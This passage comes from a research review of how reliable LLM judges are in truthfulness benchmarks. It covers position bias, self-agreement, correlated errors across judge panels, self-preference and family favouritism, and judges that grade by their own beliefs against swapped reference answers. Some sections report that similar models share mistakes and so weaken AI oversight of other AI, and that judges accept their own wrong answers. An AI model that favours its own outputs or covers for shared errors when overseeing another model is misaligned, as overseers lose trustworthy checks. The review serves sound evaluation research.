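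| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.125 | 12.2% | 21.9% | 0.988 |
| Qwen 3 8B | 0.192 | 18.9% | 36.7% | 0.992 |

Order affected the typical judge more when it was judging correctness than when it was judging preference. The average flip rate rose from 9.9% on MT-Bench (preference) to 17.3% on JudgeBench (correctness), though the two strongest judges flipped even less on JudgeBench. Norman and colleagues switched off or limited the models' reasoning, and the same judges might do better with full reasoning.

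The position bias figures are more reliable for ranking judges than for measuring the size of the bias. If a judge never declares a tie, its position bias can be at most half its flip rate. In the earlier example, a flip rate of 20% gave a bias of 0.10. Qwen 3 8B's bias was about as large as its flip rate, so ties or some other difference in the calculation must have affected the result.

Yang and colleagues also found that stronger judges flip less on LLMBar, an adversarial set of 419 pairs. The flip rate was 32.0% for the very small Qwen3-1.7B and 11.7% to 14.7% for four MiniMax models. Across eight judges, accuracy and flip rate had a correlation of −0.957, but the judges came from only two families. The pattern does not always hold. In tests by Shaik and colleagues, Qwen3-8B flipped on 37.3% of JudgeBench pairs and the smaller Qwen3-4B on 31.5%.

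A low flip rate on one task does not guarantee a low rate on another. Claude Haiku 4.5 showed little net bias on MT-Bench, but *BayesJudge* (2026) found that the same model strongly favored the second position when comparing summaries. Of the 908 comparisons in which order affected its choice, it picked whichever summary came second in 794 and whichever came first in only one.

### Where order can matter in truthfulness tests

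JudgeBench is the most direct evidence that order affects judgements of correctness. *Tampered ML* (2026) adds a more specific case, in which judges chose between a research design and a copy with a planted flaw. They often picked the sound design in only one of the two orders. Even then, their written reasons usually identified the flaw. According to another model that checked these reasons, Claude Opus 4.6 had caught the flaw in 92.0% of such cases. A judge can therefore notice an error in one order and still prefer the flawed version in the other.

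*Towards Reliable Generative AI-Driven Scaffolding* (2025) tested judges on study advice, some of which contained hallucinations. The judges were consistent on 70.5% to 77.3% of pairs. They were older models, such as GPT-3.5-Turbo, so current judges may well do better.

Most truthfulness tests grade one answer at a time, so there is no second answer to swap, but the order in which the prompt lists the possible grades may still affect the verdict. Xu, Hirasawa and colleagues (2026), in *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?*, asked six open models to rate single texts from 1 to 5 and varied the order of the five scores in the prompt. Without position bias, a judge would choose each place in the list 20% of the time. On a set of summaries, Gemma-3-27B chose the last place 31.4% of the time and the first 11.5%. GPT-OSS-20B had the opposite bias, and the larger GPT-OSS-120B was close to even. The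 SimpleQA judge chooses from a list of three grades, so its verdicts on borderline answers could also depend on which grade comes first.

A judge checking a long answer has to assess a list of claims. *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (2026) provides the nearest evidence on whether their order matters. It compared checking several criteria in one prompt with checking each separately. The single prompt lowered accuracy in seven of eight settings. It also made a small judge, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, more likely to mark criteria as met, especially those early or in the middle of the list. If the same happens with factual claims, a false statement near the start of a biography would be more likely to pass than one near the end. Checking each claim in its own prompt avoids this but requires more calls to the judge.

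Order also matters more when a judge chooses among more answers. When Shi and colleagues asked judges to pick the best of three answers instead of two, GPT-4o's consistency fell from 76% to 68%, and GPT-3.5-Turbo's fell from 70% to 34%.

Order matters in NLI because one of the two texts is the premise, so a change of verdict after a swap is often correct, as with the two BSkyB dates. Contradiction, however, should hold in both directions. In *Math Natural Language Inference* (2025), about a tenth of the contradictions that language models found between mathematical statements disappeared when the statements were swapped. *Accurate, yet inconsistent?* (2021) found that earlier language models were much less consistent than people when the two sentences were reversed.

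Semantic entropy puts two equivalent answers in separate groups if the judge wrongly finds that one doesn't entail the other. SelfCheckGPT gives the judge each pair in only one order, so if a contradiction verdict depends on the order, it could raise or lower the score without anyone noticing.

None of these studies measured how much the order of answers changes a model's hallucination rate or a detector's AUROC. They also didn't test whether placing the reference answer before or after the model's answer changes a correctness judge's verdicts. Both would be easy to test, because researchers could reuse the same answers and change only the prompt.

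### What judging in both orders can fix

The standard remedy for position bias is to run the judge in both orders and combine the verdicts. Researchers usually count a win only if the same answer wins both times, and treat a flipped verdict as a tie. This prevents a fixed preference for one position from favoring either model.

Randomizing the order of each pair takes less compute, but it removes the advantage only on average and leaves individual verdicts unreliable. Randomizing also matters because, according to Norman and colleagues, the standard way of loading RewardBench for prompted judges puts the better answer first in every pair, so a judge that always picked the first answer would be right every time. Kappa would be zero for every judge, good or bad, because the correct label never varies. With a random order, kappa ranged from 0.616 to 0.898.

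Running both orders takes twice as many runs, and longer lists need more. For lists of scores, Xu and colleagues found that a few random orders were enough. Among judges that benefited, three orders gave about two-thirds of the improvement that ten did, and five gave about 85%. But averaging across orders clearly improved agreement with people in only 8 of 12 combinations of judge and dataset, mostly where the judge was strongly biased to begin with.

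Shaik and colleagues tried to avoid the second run by training a simple classifier on a judge's internal activity just before its first verdict. The classifier predicted flips with an AUROC of 0.62 to 0.85. The lower end is too weak to rely on, and the method needs access to the model's internals.

Treating flips as ties also discards information. GPT-4o-mini would produce ties on 38% of JudgeBench pairs, although every pair has a right answer. In cases like those in *Tampered ML*, some of the discarded verdicts would be correct and well reasoned. Dropping the flipped pairs could be worse, because it would leave mostly easier pairs and make the judge look more accurate than it is.

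A judge can give the same verdict in both orders and still be wrong. Shaik and colleagues tested small judges on JudgeBench pairs and found that when swapping the answers did not flip a judge's verdict, its first verdict matched the correct label only 60% to 69% of the time. Averaging over both orders would not correct the other 31% to 40%.

### When a judge agrees with itself

Researchers often check a judge by running it several times on the same items. This is not enough, because a judge that always chose the first answer would give the same verdict every time without reading either one. Norman and colleagues found that the two judges with the highest repeatability on MT-Bench, Qwen 3 8B and Gemini 2.5 Flash, also had the largest position bias of the 21 tested.

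High repeatability shows only that a judge's verdict does not depend much on chance. It is not a sign of bias, since six of the eight judges with repeatability above 0.95 had a position bias of at most 0.057.

For the same reason, asking one judge several times and taking a majority vote adds little. Yang and colleagues tried this at a setting that makes the judge's output more random. On LLMBar, Qwen3-1.7B was right 46.3% of the time with one vote, 47.5% with three and 48.2% with five. Even independent votes would not have helped this judge, because when each vote is more likely to be wrong than right, the majority is wrong more often than a single vote.

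Across juries made of one repeated judge, the usual formula for independent votes gave predictions that differed from actual accuracy by a median of 7.8 percentage points on LLMBar and 9.3 on PandaLM, another set of paired answers. A formula that allowed for correlated errors was off by only 0.8 and 0.4. On LLMBar, the correlation between errors was 0.66 to 0.71 for MiniMax judges and 0.94 to 0.97 for Qwen3 judges, where 1 would mean that every vote repeats the same mistakes.

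### When judges agree with one another

A panel of different models can be barely more accurate than its best judge, even though each model might catch the others' mistakes. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested nine judges from seven model families on 1,000 natural language inference items from MultiNLI. For each item, Kohli treated the most common label chosen by 100 people as correct. The panel's majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single judge. In a simulation where judges of the same accuracy made independent errors, the panel reached about 94%.

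A short calculation shows why nine judges can be worth about two. Suppose we average the errors of k equally accurate judges. If their errors are independent, the variance of the average is 1/k of a single judge's variance. If each pair of judges has an error correlation of r, it is larger:

(1 + (k − 1) × r) / k

Kohli's panel has 9 judges (k) with an average correlation (r) of 0.391, so the result is (1 + 8 × 0.391) / 9, or 0.46. This is close to the 0.50 that two independent judges would give. The inverse, 9 / 4.128, is the effective number of independent judges, 2.18. This number would fall from 9 to 1 as r rose from 0 to 1. Adding more judges with the same correlation could never raise the effective number above 1 / 0.391, or about 2.6.

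All nine judges were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items, while less than one such item would have been expected if their errors were independent. In about half of these cases, the wrong answer was "contradiction", although that was the right label for only 16.5% of all items. A consistency check that used this panel might therefore find too many contradictions and overestimate hallucinations. Some of the 51 items were hard for people too, since no label won half of the human votes on 22 of them.

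Unanimity is still some evidence that a verdict is correct. When all nine judges agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, compared with 63.1% when at least one dissented. But nine independent judges who all agreed would have been wrong on only about 0.02% of items, so this panel's unanimity is much weaker evidence than agreement among independent judges would be.

Weighting each vote by the judge's accuracy raised the panel's score by only 0.2 points. Asking the judges to reason step by step lowered the score to 69.2% and made their errors more alike. On the other two NLI datasets, the best single judge beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 points. However, Kohli needed the correct labels to identify the best judge. The average judge on MultiNLI scored about 67.5%, so the panel would still help someone who had to choose a judge without those labels.

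Letting judges debate may change more verdicts than voting does. When Yang and colleagues paired Qwen3-1.7B with the much stronger GLM-5.1, accuracy rose by 31.7 percentage points between the first round and the final decision. But their software recorded any unreadable first-round verdict as a vote for answer A and did not log how often this happened, so they do not claim that debate caused the gain.

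### When judges agree with people

Agreement with people is the strongest of these checks because the labels come from outside the judges, but the result depends on how researchers calculate agreement. Norman and colleagues attribute the gap between 85% agreement on MT-Bench and a kappa of about 0.48 to chance agreement, which they put at about one third. But chance agreement of one third would give a kappa of (0.85 − 0.33) / (1 − 0.33), or about 0.78, not 0.48.

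Ties probably explain most of the remaining difference, since judges and people may disagree about when two answers are equally good. The 85% excludes pairs that people called ties, while the kappa apparently includes them. A kappa of 0.48 corresponds to about 65% agreement, close to the 66% that Zheng and colleagues found for GPT-4 with ties counted.

A judge's rank also depends on the benchmark.

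| Benchmark | What the labels record | Lowest and highest kappa among 21 judges |
|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench | Which answer people preferred | 0.376 to 0.511 |
| JudgeBench | Which answer is correct | 0.271 to 0.875 |
| RewardBench | Which answer the benchmark marks as chosen | 0.616 to 0.898 |

Llama 3.3 70B fell 15 places, from fifth on MT-Bench to 20th on JudgeBench, though the paper's abstract gives the largest shift as 14. MT-Bench scores are so close together that small differences can move a judge many places, but Llama's kappa also fell, from 0.465 to 0.283. Anyone who chose it because it matched human preferences would have had a poor judge of correctness. Only Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 stayed in the top four on all three benchmarks.

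People also disagree with one another, which limits what their labels can prove. Yang and colleagues compared the best judge's kappa with the kappa that human annotators reached on the same material. On PandaLM, the judge scored 0.753 and people scored 0.920, so the judge had room to improve. On 200 answers to technical questions, the judge scored 0.620 and people scored only 0.562. When people agree this little, a judge could raise its kappa by copying their mistakes, and only a separate check of the facts would reveal that.

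## Do judges favour their own answers, or share the same mistakes?

When a model judges its own answers, it may rate them above equally good answers from other models. This is called self-preference, and a familiar style alone could cause it. A model can also accept its own false answer because it still has the false belief that led to it. Rewording the answer might remove the effect of style but would not change the belief, and a different model with the same belief would make the same mistake.

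### Recognition or familiarity

*LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (Panickssery, Bowman and Feng, 2024) tested whether judges prefer their own text because they recognize it. GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 summarized 2,000 news articles. Each model was then given pairs of unlabelled summaries, one of them its own, and asked in separate prompts which was better and which it had written. GPT-4 identified its own summaries 73.5% of the time.

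When two of these models judged the same pairs, their average preferences for their own summaries added up to more than 100%. If each model gives its own summary a 60% chance of being better, for example, at least one must be overrating itself. This is evidence of bias even though the study did not collect human ratings.

Panickssery and colleagues then trained GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 to recognize their own summaries, which raised their accuracy above 90%. The better a model recognized its summaries, the more it preferred them, and the relationship was roughly linear. Models trained on unrelated tasks, such as comparing the lengths of summaries, followed the same trend. The researchers do not treat this as proof that recognition causes preference. The training also made the models more confident in their choices generally, which may have pushed both recognition and preference scores away from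 50%.

A judge could also favour its own text without recognizing it, because the text is familiar. Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri (2025), in *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, measured familiarity by perplexity, which is low when a model assigns high probability to a text's words. They used Chatbot Arena conversations in which users had voted for one of two answers. Four of the six open models they tested favoured low-perplexity answers more strongly than people did. When the difference in perplexity was the same, most of the judges treated their own answers and other models' answers alike.

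One of those four models, oasst-pythia-12b, fits the explanation poorly, because it favoured familiar text but appeared to underrate its own answers. GPT-4 had the largest self-preference of all, but Wataoka and colleagues could not test the explanation on it because they could not obtain its perplexity values.

### A better model may be right to prefer itself

GPT-4's self-preference score in that study shows how hard it is to separate bias from quality. GPT-4 agreed with users 94.5% of the time when they preferred its own answer, but only 42.5% of the time when they preferred the other answer. Wataoka and colleagues use the difference, 0.520, as the score.

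A judge with no bias could get an even higher score. Users preferred GPT-4's answer in 88% of the 2,238 comparisons behind these figures. Suppose its answer was better in 95% of them, and each user's vote was wrong 10% of the time. Two such users would agree on 82% of pairs, close to the 81% that Zheng and colleagues found between people. A flawless judge would agree with 99% of the votes for GPT-4 but only 32% of the votes against it, because most of those would be mistakes. Its self-preference score would be 0.67. The same voting errors would give a weak model a negative score, which may be why oasst-pythia-12b and two other open models had one.

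Questions with checkable answers avoid noisy votes. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2025) tested 11 judges on mathematics, factual knowledge and programming. Stronger models chose their own answers more often, and were usually right to. On MATH500 mathematics problems where exactly one of the two answers was correct, Qwen2.5-72B was right about 97% of the times it chose its own.

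It did much worse when its own answer was wrong, choosing that answer over a correct one 86% of the time on MATH500 and 73% of the time on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge. Chen and colleagues call this harmful self-preference. But a model that cannot solve a problem will probably struggle to judge anyone's solution to it, so this one might have chosen another model's wrong answer just as often.

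### Swapping in another model's wrong answer

Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, tested this possibility directly. Their control has four steps:

1. Find questions on which the judge's own answer was wrong, or worse than a comparison model's answer.
2. Show the judge both answers, in both orders, and record the average probability that it votes for its own.
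3. Replace the judge's answer with a wrong or worse answer from a third model, keep the comparison answer, and record the probability again.
4. Subtract the second probability from the first.

For a question x, the difference is:

Δ(x) = s(x, own answer, comparison answer) − s(x, substitute answer, comparison answer)

Here s is the probability that the judge votes for the first answer in the brackets. If several substitutes are available, the researchers average over them. The remaining self-preference is the average of Δ over all questions.

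For example, Qwen2.5-7B judged which answers to TruthfulQA questions were more truthful. In the 441 comparisons where its own answer was worse, it chose that answer with an average probability of 38.4%, compared with 26.7% for other models' worse answers. Only the difference, 11.7 percentage points, can count as self-preference. The other 26.7 points are ordinary judging errors, which would distort a truthfulness test no matter which model wrote the answer.

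The study covered nine datasets and 16 models. The abstract describes its best-known figure, 89.6%, as the share of self-preference found in the statistically significant results, but the introduction describes it as the share explained by the judges' general unreliability. The results support the introduction, because averaging the reduction in measured self-preference over 50 of the 54 combinations of judge and dataset gives 89.6%. Including the other four, all on news summaries, gives 93.5%.

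Judges varied widely around this average. In 21 of the 54 combinations, self-preference fell to zero or below. In 28, a statistically significant preference remained, averaging about a quarter of the original figure. The table shows some of the results.

| Judge | Task | Votes for its own worse answer | Votes for others' worse answers | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | TruthfulQA | 38.4% | 26.7% | +11.7 |
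| Llama-3.1-8B | TruthfulQA | 37.6% | 28.5% | +9.1 |
| Gemma-2-9B | TruthfulQA | 28.9% | 16.6% | +12.3 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | MMLU | 65.4% | 42.1% | +23.3 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | MMLU | 62.0% | 42.7% | +19.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | MATH500 | 32.9% | 37.6% | −4.7 |
| GPT-4 | XSUM news summaries | 47.2% | 70.0% | −22.8 |

Truthfulness had the smallest average reduction of any task, at 68%, and all three judges still clearly favoured their own answers. But the judges were small models, and the study took a majority vote by GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 1.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3 as the truth. If the three voting models shared a mistaken belief, the wrong answer would have counted as the better one.

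The GPT-4 result conflicts with the earlier work on news summaries, where GPT-4 seemed to favour itself. After the control, GPT-4 was less likely to vote for its own poor summaries than for other models' poor summaries. This may be because the substitutes came from newer models, such as Llama-3.1-405B, whose summaries could have been better than GPT-4's even when both lost to the comparison summary.

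The control also removes some of the effect of shared mistakes. If a substitute gives the same wrong answer as the judge, the judge may vote for it because it rates that answer as correct, and that vote lowers the measured self-preference. Roytburg and colleagues repeated part of the analysis using only substitutes with the same final answer as the judge. Three of the larger judges still favoured their own version by 8 to 13 points, and the other eight judges showed no such preference. Something beyond the final answer, such as the style or the reasoning, must influence those three judges' votes.

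### Medical answers

*Verification Mirage* (Jin, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) found a much larger effect in judgements of correctness. Six open models that take images and text as input answered questions about medical images. Each model then judged, in a new conversation, whether its own answer was correct. On average, the models accepted 71.0% of their wrong answers.

To measure the effect of authorship, the researchers had every model judge every model's wrong answers without being told which model had written them, giving 122,364 verdicts. They adjusted for how lenient each judge was and how easily judges accepted each model's errors. For Lingshu-7B, the odds of accepting a wrong answer (acceptances per rejection) were 2.32 times as high when the answer was its own (95% confidence interval 2.06 to 2.62). For MedGemma-1.5-4B they were 8.53 times as high (7.37 to 9.87), and the other four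 models fell in between. If a judge accepted 60% of other models' errors, it would accept about 78% of its own at the lowest ratio and 93% at the highest.

In a smaller test with equal numbers of right and wrong answers, the models favoured their own answers in both groups, but more strongly when the answers were wrong. The difference averaged 7.09 percentage points (interval 2.21 to 11.97) and ranged from 26 points for Gemma-4 to −7 for Phi-4, whose interval included zero.

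These judges had to decide whether an answer was right, so the study is directly relevant to judging truthfulness. But the models may have been repeating their mistakes rather than favouring their own answers. When they answered the same questions again without seeing their earlier wrong answers, they gave the same or a compatible wrong answer 79.0% of the time. In a stricter check, only 8.3% of the new answers were correct. A model that misreads a scan the same way twice will accept its earlier answer even if it doesn't recognize the answer as its own.

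*The Judge Is Not Impartial* (Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues, 2026) tested more recent models. Eight models answered 620 questions from practising US doctors, and each model then ranked all eight answers, with the names hidden and the order shuffled. The researchers compared the rank each model gave its own answer with the average rank that answer got from the other seven models. A model that ranked its own answer highly therefore did not count as biased if the others ranked it just as highly.

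Models ranked their own answers an average of 1.22 places higher than the other judges did (95% confidence interval 1.18 to 1.26). All eight models showed this bias, from 0.32 places for Qwen 3.8 27B to 2.94 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Claude Opus 5 ranked its answers above 99.4% of the competing ones, but its bias was only 0.97 places because the other judges also ranked them highly. Removing the scoring criteria left the average about the same, at 1.26 places. In simulated consultations with patients, the average was between 0.53 and 0.62 places.

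The choice of measure can reverse the result for a single judge. On a scale from 0 to 5, GPT-5.6 Terra scored its own answers 0.75 points lower than the other judges did, yet it ranked them 2.22 places higher. It may give low scores to all the models.

The study compares models with one another, and its review by physicians was incomplete. Its ranks combine accuracy with usefulness, completeness and other qualities, so they do not show how often a judge accepted a false claim. The judge's beliefs could again explain part of the effect. A model that believes a certain drug is the best treatment will recommend it and give a high rank to answers that recommend it.

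### What authorship labels do

In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) removed writing style altogether. Ten models each made 30 selections of 20 story elements from a fixed list of 200. The models then rated all 300 selections from 1 to 7 without knowing which model had made them. The selections still differed enough between models that a simple classifier identified the source 50.7% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing.

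Seven of the ten judges gave their own selections higher average scores. After the researchers excluded two judges that barely distinguished between selections, and controlled for the quality of the selections and how generously each judge scored, the difference was 0.003 points (95% confidence interval −0.05 to 0.06). With those two judges included, the difference was 0.181 points (0.13 to 0.23), but an analysis that let the effect vary between judges found no significant preference even with all ten.

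Telling a judge who made a selection had a clearer effect. Chae and colleagues labelled selections as the judge's own or as another language model's, sometimes falsely. The "own" label raised the average score by 0.43 points compared with the "other" label, and the true source made no significant difference. Originality scores rose by 0.53 points (0.47 to 0.60). In a second test, which scored research proposals from 1 to 10, the "own" label raised overall scores by about 0.20 points but lowered feasibility scores by 0.12. Neither task has correct answers, so the size of the effect on truthfulness verdicts is unknown.

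Model names had the opposite effect in the medical rankings, where self-preference fell by 0.094 places (0.040 to 0.148) when Ansari and colleagues showed them. A judge that sees "GPT-5.6 Sol" may not connect the name with itself, whereas "your own" is unambiguous. In the earlier news experiment by Panickssery and colleagues, swapping the source labels reversed the preferences of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 on one dataset but made no clear difference on the other. Labels can therefore matter a lot, but their effect seems to depend on the wording, the judge and the task.

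### Shared errors without self-recognition

A judge can share a mistake with a model it has never seen. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured how similar two models' mistakes are on multiple-choice questions. Their measure has the same form as Cohen's kappa:

similarity = (c_obs − c_exp) / (1 − c_exp)

The observed agreement, c_obs, is the average probability that the two models choose the same option. The expected agreement, c_exp, is what two equally accurate models would reach if their errors were unrelated. If the models give the correct option average probabilities of a₁ and a₂, and every question has n options, then:

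c_exp = a₁ × a₂ + (1 − a₁) × (1 − a₂) / (n − 1)

Suppose two models are each right 60% of the time on questions with four options. Their expected agreement is 0.36 + 0.16 / 3, or about 0.41. If they actually agree 70% of the time, their similarity is about 0.49. Unlike measures that record only whether each model was right, this one counts two different wrong answers as disagreement.

Goel and colleagues then had nine judges mark written answers from 39 models as right or wrong, using 8,707 difficult questions. The judges had no reference answers, so they had to rely on their own knowledge. They gave higher scores to models whose errors resembled their own, and the average correlation between score and similarity was 0.84. Some of the higher scores were deserved, because more accurate models also tend to resemble good judges. After controlling for accuracy, the correlations were between 0.35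 and 0.65.

This bias can reverse a ranking. Qwen2.5-72B accepted 71% of the answers from Qwen2.5-7B, a smaller model in its family, and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B, even though Llama was more accurate on the multiple-choice version of the questions (51% compared with 41%). The study shows a correlation but cannot prove that similarity caused the higher scores, because nobody knows how to make a model less similar to a judge without also changing its abilities. A simple explanation is that a judge without a reference answer tends to accept answers that match its own.

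### Why the test cannot see a shared false belief

Suppose a judge and the model it assesses each answer 800 of 1,000 questions correctly, and the judge accepts exactly those answers that match its own. The table shows the results if both are wrong on 120 of the questions and give the same wrong answer on 100 of those.

| | Judge's belief is true | Judge's belief is false |
|---|---|---|
| **Judged model is right** | 720 answers, correctly accepted | 80 answers, wrongly rejected |
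| **Judged model is wrong** | 80 answers, correctly rejected | 100 with the same mistake, wrongly accepted; 20 with a different mistake, correctly rejected |

The judge accepts 820 of 1,000 answers, so it reports an accuracy of 82%, close to the true 80%. But it accepted 100 of the 200 false answers and rejected 80 of the 800 correct ones. These errors nearly cancel out in the overall score.

Suppose the judge also assesses an equally accurate model whose errors are unrelated to its own. Both would be wrong on about 40 questions, and they might make the same mistake on ten of them. The judge would accept the 640 answers on which both are right and the ten shared mistakes, for a reported accuracy of 65%. The reported accuracies of two equally truthful models would therefore differ by 17 points.

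The 100 shared mistakes look just like the 720 shared truths, because the judge and the judged model agree in both cases. Asking the judge to explain its verdict may only produce reasons for the false belief. Adding other judges helps only if at least one of them doesn't share that belief, and on 51 of Kohli's 1,000 items all nine judges were wrong. When researchers use the judge to test a hallucination detector, the judge will label a shared mistake as correct. If the detector works by checking consistency and the model repeats the mistake every time, the detector will rate it as low-risk and be scored as right for missing it, which is called mutual bias.

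The problem may grow as models improve. Goel and colleagues grouped 130 models by accuracy on two benchmarks and compared each model with others in its group from different developers. The more accurate models made more similar mistakes, and harder questions explained little of this trend. If it holds for newer models, a judge will have fewer errors to find but miss a larger share of them. For example, a model might make 50 mistakes instead of 200, but a judge that shares 40 of them would catch only ten.

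### Preference leakage between related models

Preference leakage is a judge's favouritism towards a related model, such as one from the same family or one trained on text the judge wrote. It can bias a test even when no model judges itself.

The medical rankings provide strong evidence that judges favour answers from their own model family. The study by Ansari and colleagues included two models from each of four families. On average, judges ranked their own family's two answers 1.27 places higher than judges from other families did (95% confidence interval 1.23 to 1.31). The researchers caution that this average includes judges' rankings of their own answers, so it does not separate self-preference from favouritism towards the other model in the family.

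Combining the two averages roughly separates self-preference from family preference. Suppose an author ranks its own answer a places above the average from the other three families, and the author's relative ranks that answer b places above the same average. The family result means that (a + b) / 2 = 1.27. The self-preference result compares the author with seven judges, one of which is the relative, so a − b / 7 = 1.22. Solving these gives a of about 1.4 and b of about 1.2. Most of the apparent self-preference in this study therefore seems to be a preference that the whole family shares, and using a relative as the judge would barely reduce it.

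*Play Favorites* (Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues, 2025) used human ratings to test whether judges favour their own answers and those of models in the same family. Trained annotators scored 5,364 answers and summaries on qualities including factual correctness and faithfulness. The researchers then predicted each judge's scores from the human scores, with one term for the judge's own answers and another for answers from its family. In their illustration, a judge that gives its own answer 0.65 and an equally good answer from another model 0.40 has a self-preference of 0.25.

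GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet favoured both their own answers and those of related models, while Llama 3 8B rated its own answers too low. But the human annotators' chance-corrected agreement averaged only 0.28, partly because most scores were high. If the human scores are a noisy measure of quality, the method may count some of a strong model's real advantage as bias.

Neither study tested for leakage through training data. Researchers could test for it by training one copy of a model on the judge's text and another copy on text from an unrelated model, then comparing the judge's scores for the two copies with human ratings.

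### Do the usual remedies work?

Choosing a judge from another family should avoid most of the favouritism in the medical rankings, but not every study finds that family matters. When Roytburg and colleagues left models from the judge's own family out of the substitutes, the measured self-preference hardly changed. It would have increased if the judges had strongly favoured wrong answers from their own family. A judge from another family can also share many of the judged model's mistakes. It would be safer to measure similarity on questions with known answers and choose a judge that is about equally dissimilar to all the models in the test.

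Hiding who wrote an answer is easy and prevents authorship labels from influencing the judge, but most of the self-preference described above appeared in blind tests. Self-checking prompts need particular care because they often tell the model that it is reviewing its own answer.

Paraphrasing should reduce self-preference if the cause is style or familiarity. Mahbub and Feng proposed disguising authorship by replacing words with synonyms or rewriting the answers. When Roytburg and colleagues applied their control to the reading-comprehension questions used in that work, two of the three judges showed no self-preference, which leaves little for paraphrasing to correct. The third, Llama-4-Scout, favoured its own answers by 6.5 points. Paraphrasing cannot help with a shared mistake, because a false claim such as "Sydney is Australia's capital" stays false when reworded. It may also introduce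 new errors. It could still help identify the cause, because a preference that remains after careful rewording probably comes from the content.

Asking the judge to reason before it votes has had mixed results. Chen and colleagues found that longer reasoning made judges less likely to choose their own wrong answers. With the control for authorship, reasoning lowered Llama-3.3-70B's self-preference on MMLU from 23.3 to 9.7 points, but raised Qwen2.5-14B's on MATH500 from −2.8 to 18.4.

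Jin and colleagues had more success with a narrower check. The model first answered the question again without seeing the answer under review. If the two answers disagreed, the researchers turned the disagreement into a specific question about the image, which the model answered without seeing either earlier answer. They used that response to decide whether to keep the original answer. The check overturned 23.9% of the false acceptances and 12.1% of the correct acceptances. It starts only when the two answers disagree, so it cannot catch a mistake that the model makes both times.

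## Does a judge follow the reference answer or its own beliefs?

When a reference answer conflicts with what a judge model learned in training, the judge may grade by its own beliefs instead of the reference. In reference-based grading, the judge sees a question, a reference answer and the judged model's answer, and only has to decide whether the two answers agree. It doesn't need to know which is true, so the reference should protect the test from the judge's own false beliefs.

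Grading prompts differ in whether they let the judge use its own knowledge. The prompt in *BERT-as-a-Judge* (2026) tells the judge not to rely on external knowledge, while the rules in *The Curious Case of Factual (Mis)Alignment between LLMs' Short- and Long-Form Answers* (2025) include a "World Knowledge Override" for occasional use. Others are unclear. SimpleQA's original prompt accepts a hedged answer only if it contains no incorrect information, and the prompt in *Cortex* (2026) fails any answer that "adds a false claim". If the reference doesn't cover an added claim, the judge can check it only against its own knowledge. Haas and colleagues avoided this in SimpleQA Verified, their cleaned-up set of 1,000 SimpleQA questions, by telling the judge to ignore additions that don't contradict the reference.

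### How benchmarks check their judges

Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI models, uses reference-based grading for AA-Omniscience, a benchmark of factual recall in fields such as law, health and software engineering. In *AA-Omniscience*, Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025) compared four possible judges with manual grading and chose Gemini 2.5 Flash because it matched the manual grades best, but did not report how often it did. Their grading prompt does not tell the judge to set aside its own knowledge. The current version uses a new judge, GPT-5.6 Luna, and the benchmark's entry in Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* does not report how often this judge agrees with people. The same model grades HLE-Diamond, a set of 1,000 difficult exam questions.

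| Benchmark | Judge | Published check of the judge |
|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA | A ChatGPT model | Researchers read 300 graded answers and disagreed with two grades |
| SimpleQA Verified | GPT-4.1 | Researchers rewrote the prompt after reading inconsistently graded answers, but gave no agreement rate |
| AA-Omniscience, 2025 version | Gemini 2.5 Flash | It matched manual grading better than three other models, by an unstated amount |
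| AA-Omniscience v1.1 | GPT-5.6 Luna | No figure in the methodology entry |

Wei and colleagues acknowledge that they "did not do a formal study" of SimpleQA's judge. *KoSimpleQA* (2025), a Korean benchmark that adapted SimpleQA's grading prompt, later found that the judge too readily marked wrong answers as "not attempted", which hides hallucinations. None of the checks in the table shows how the judge behaves when it disagrees with the reference answer. If strong disagreements are uncommon, a judge could handle them badly and still look accurate in a sample of 300.

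### Swapping the reference

In *Judging Against the Reference*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) created such disagreements by replacing each reference answer with a false one. They used 1,000 questions each from NQ-Open, PopQA and SciQ (science exam questions), and 452 from FreshQA (questions about facts that change at different speeds).

One question is who won the award for best goalkeeper at the 2006 football World Cup, and the original reference answer is Gianluigi Buffon. A random swap replaces this with an answer of the same type from elsewhere in the dataset, here Joyce John II, who was not a footballer. A plausible swap replaces it with a believable mistake generated by GPT-5, such as the German goalkeeper Jens Lehmann. The researchers kept only swaps that conflicted with the judges' own knowledge, and they checked the items by hand.

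GPT-4o then wrote one full answer based on the original reference and another based on the swapped one. Thirteen judges graded both answers against both references, using SimpleQA's original prompt. This gives four pairings, and the right verdict depends only on whether the answer matches the reference provided. The table shows how often three of the judges gave the right verdict on SciQ with random swaps.

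| Reference | Answer | Right verdict | GPT-4o | Qwen3-4B with reasoning | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Original | Accept | 96.3% | 99.9% | 99.8% |
| Original | Swapped | Reject | 97.6% | 96.7% | 95.2% |
| Swapped | Original | Reject | 85.5% | 24.0% | 91.8% |
| Swapped | Swapped | Accept | 14.0% | 92.7% | 98.8% |

Lee and colleagues measure the effect as an accuracy gap, which is a judge's accuracy with the original references minus its accuracy with the swapped ones. GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 98.5% to 49.8%, a gap of 48.7 points. GPT-5's fell from 97.6% to 95.3%, a gap of 2.3 points. (The first two GPT-4o figures in the table average 97.0%, not 98.5%. The paper doesn't explain this small mismatch.)

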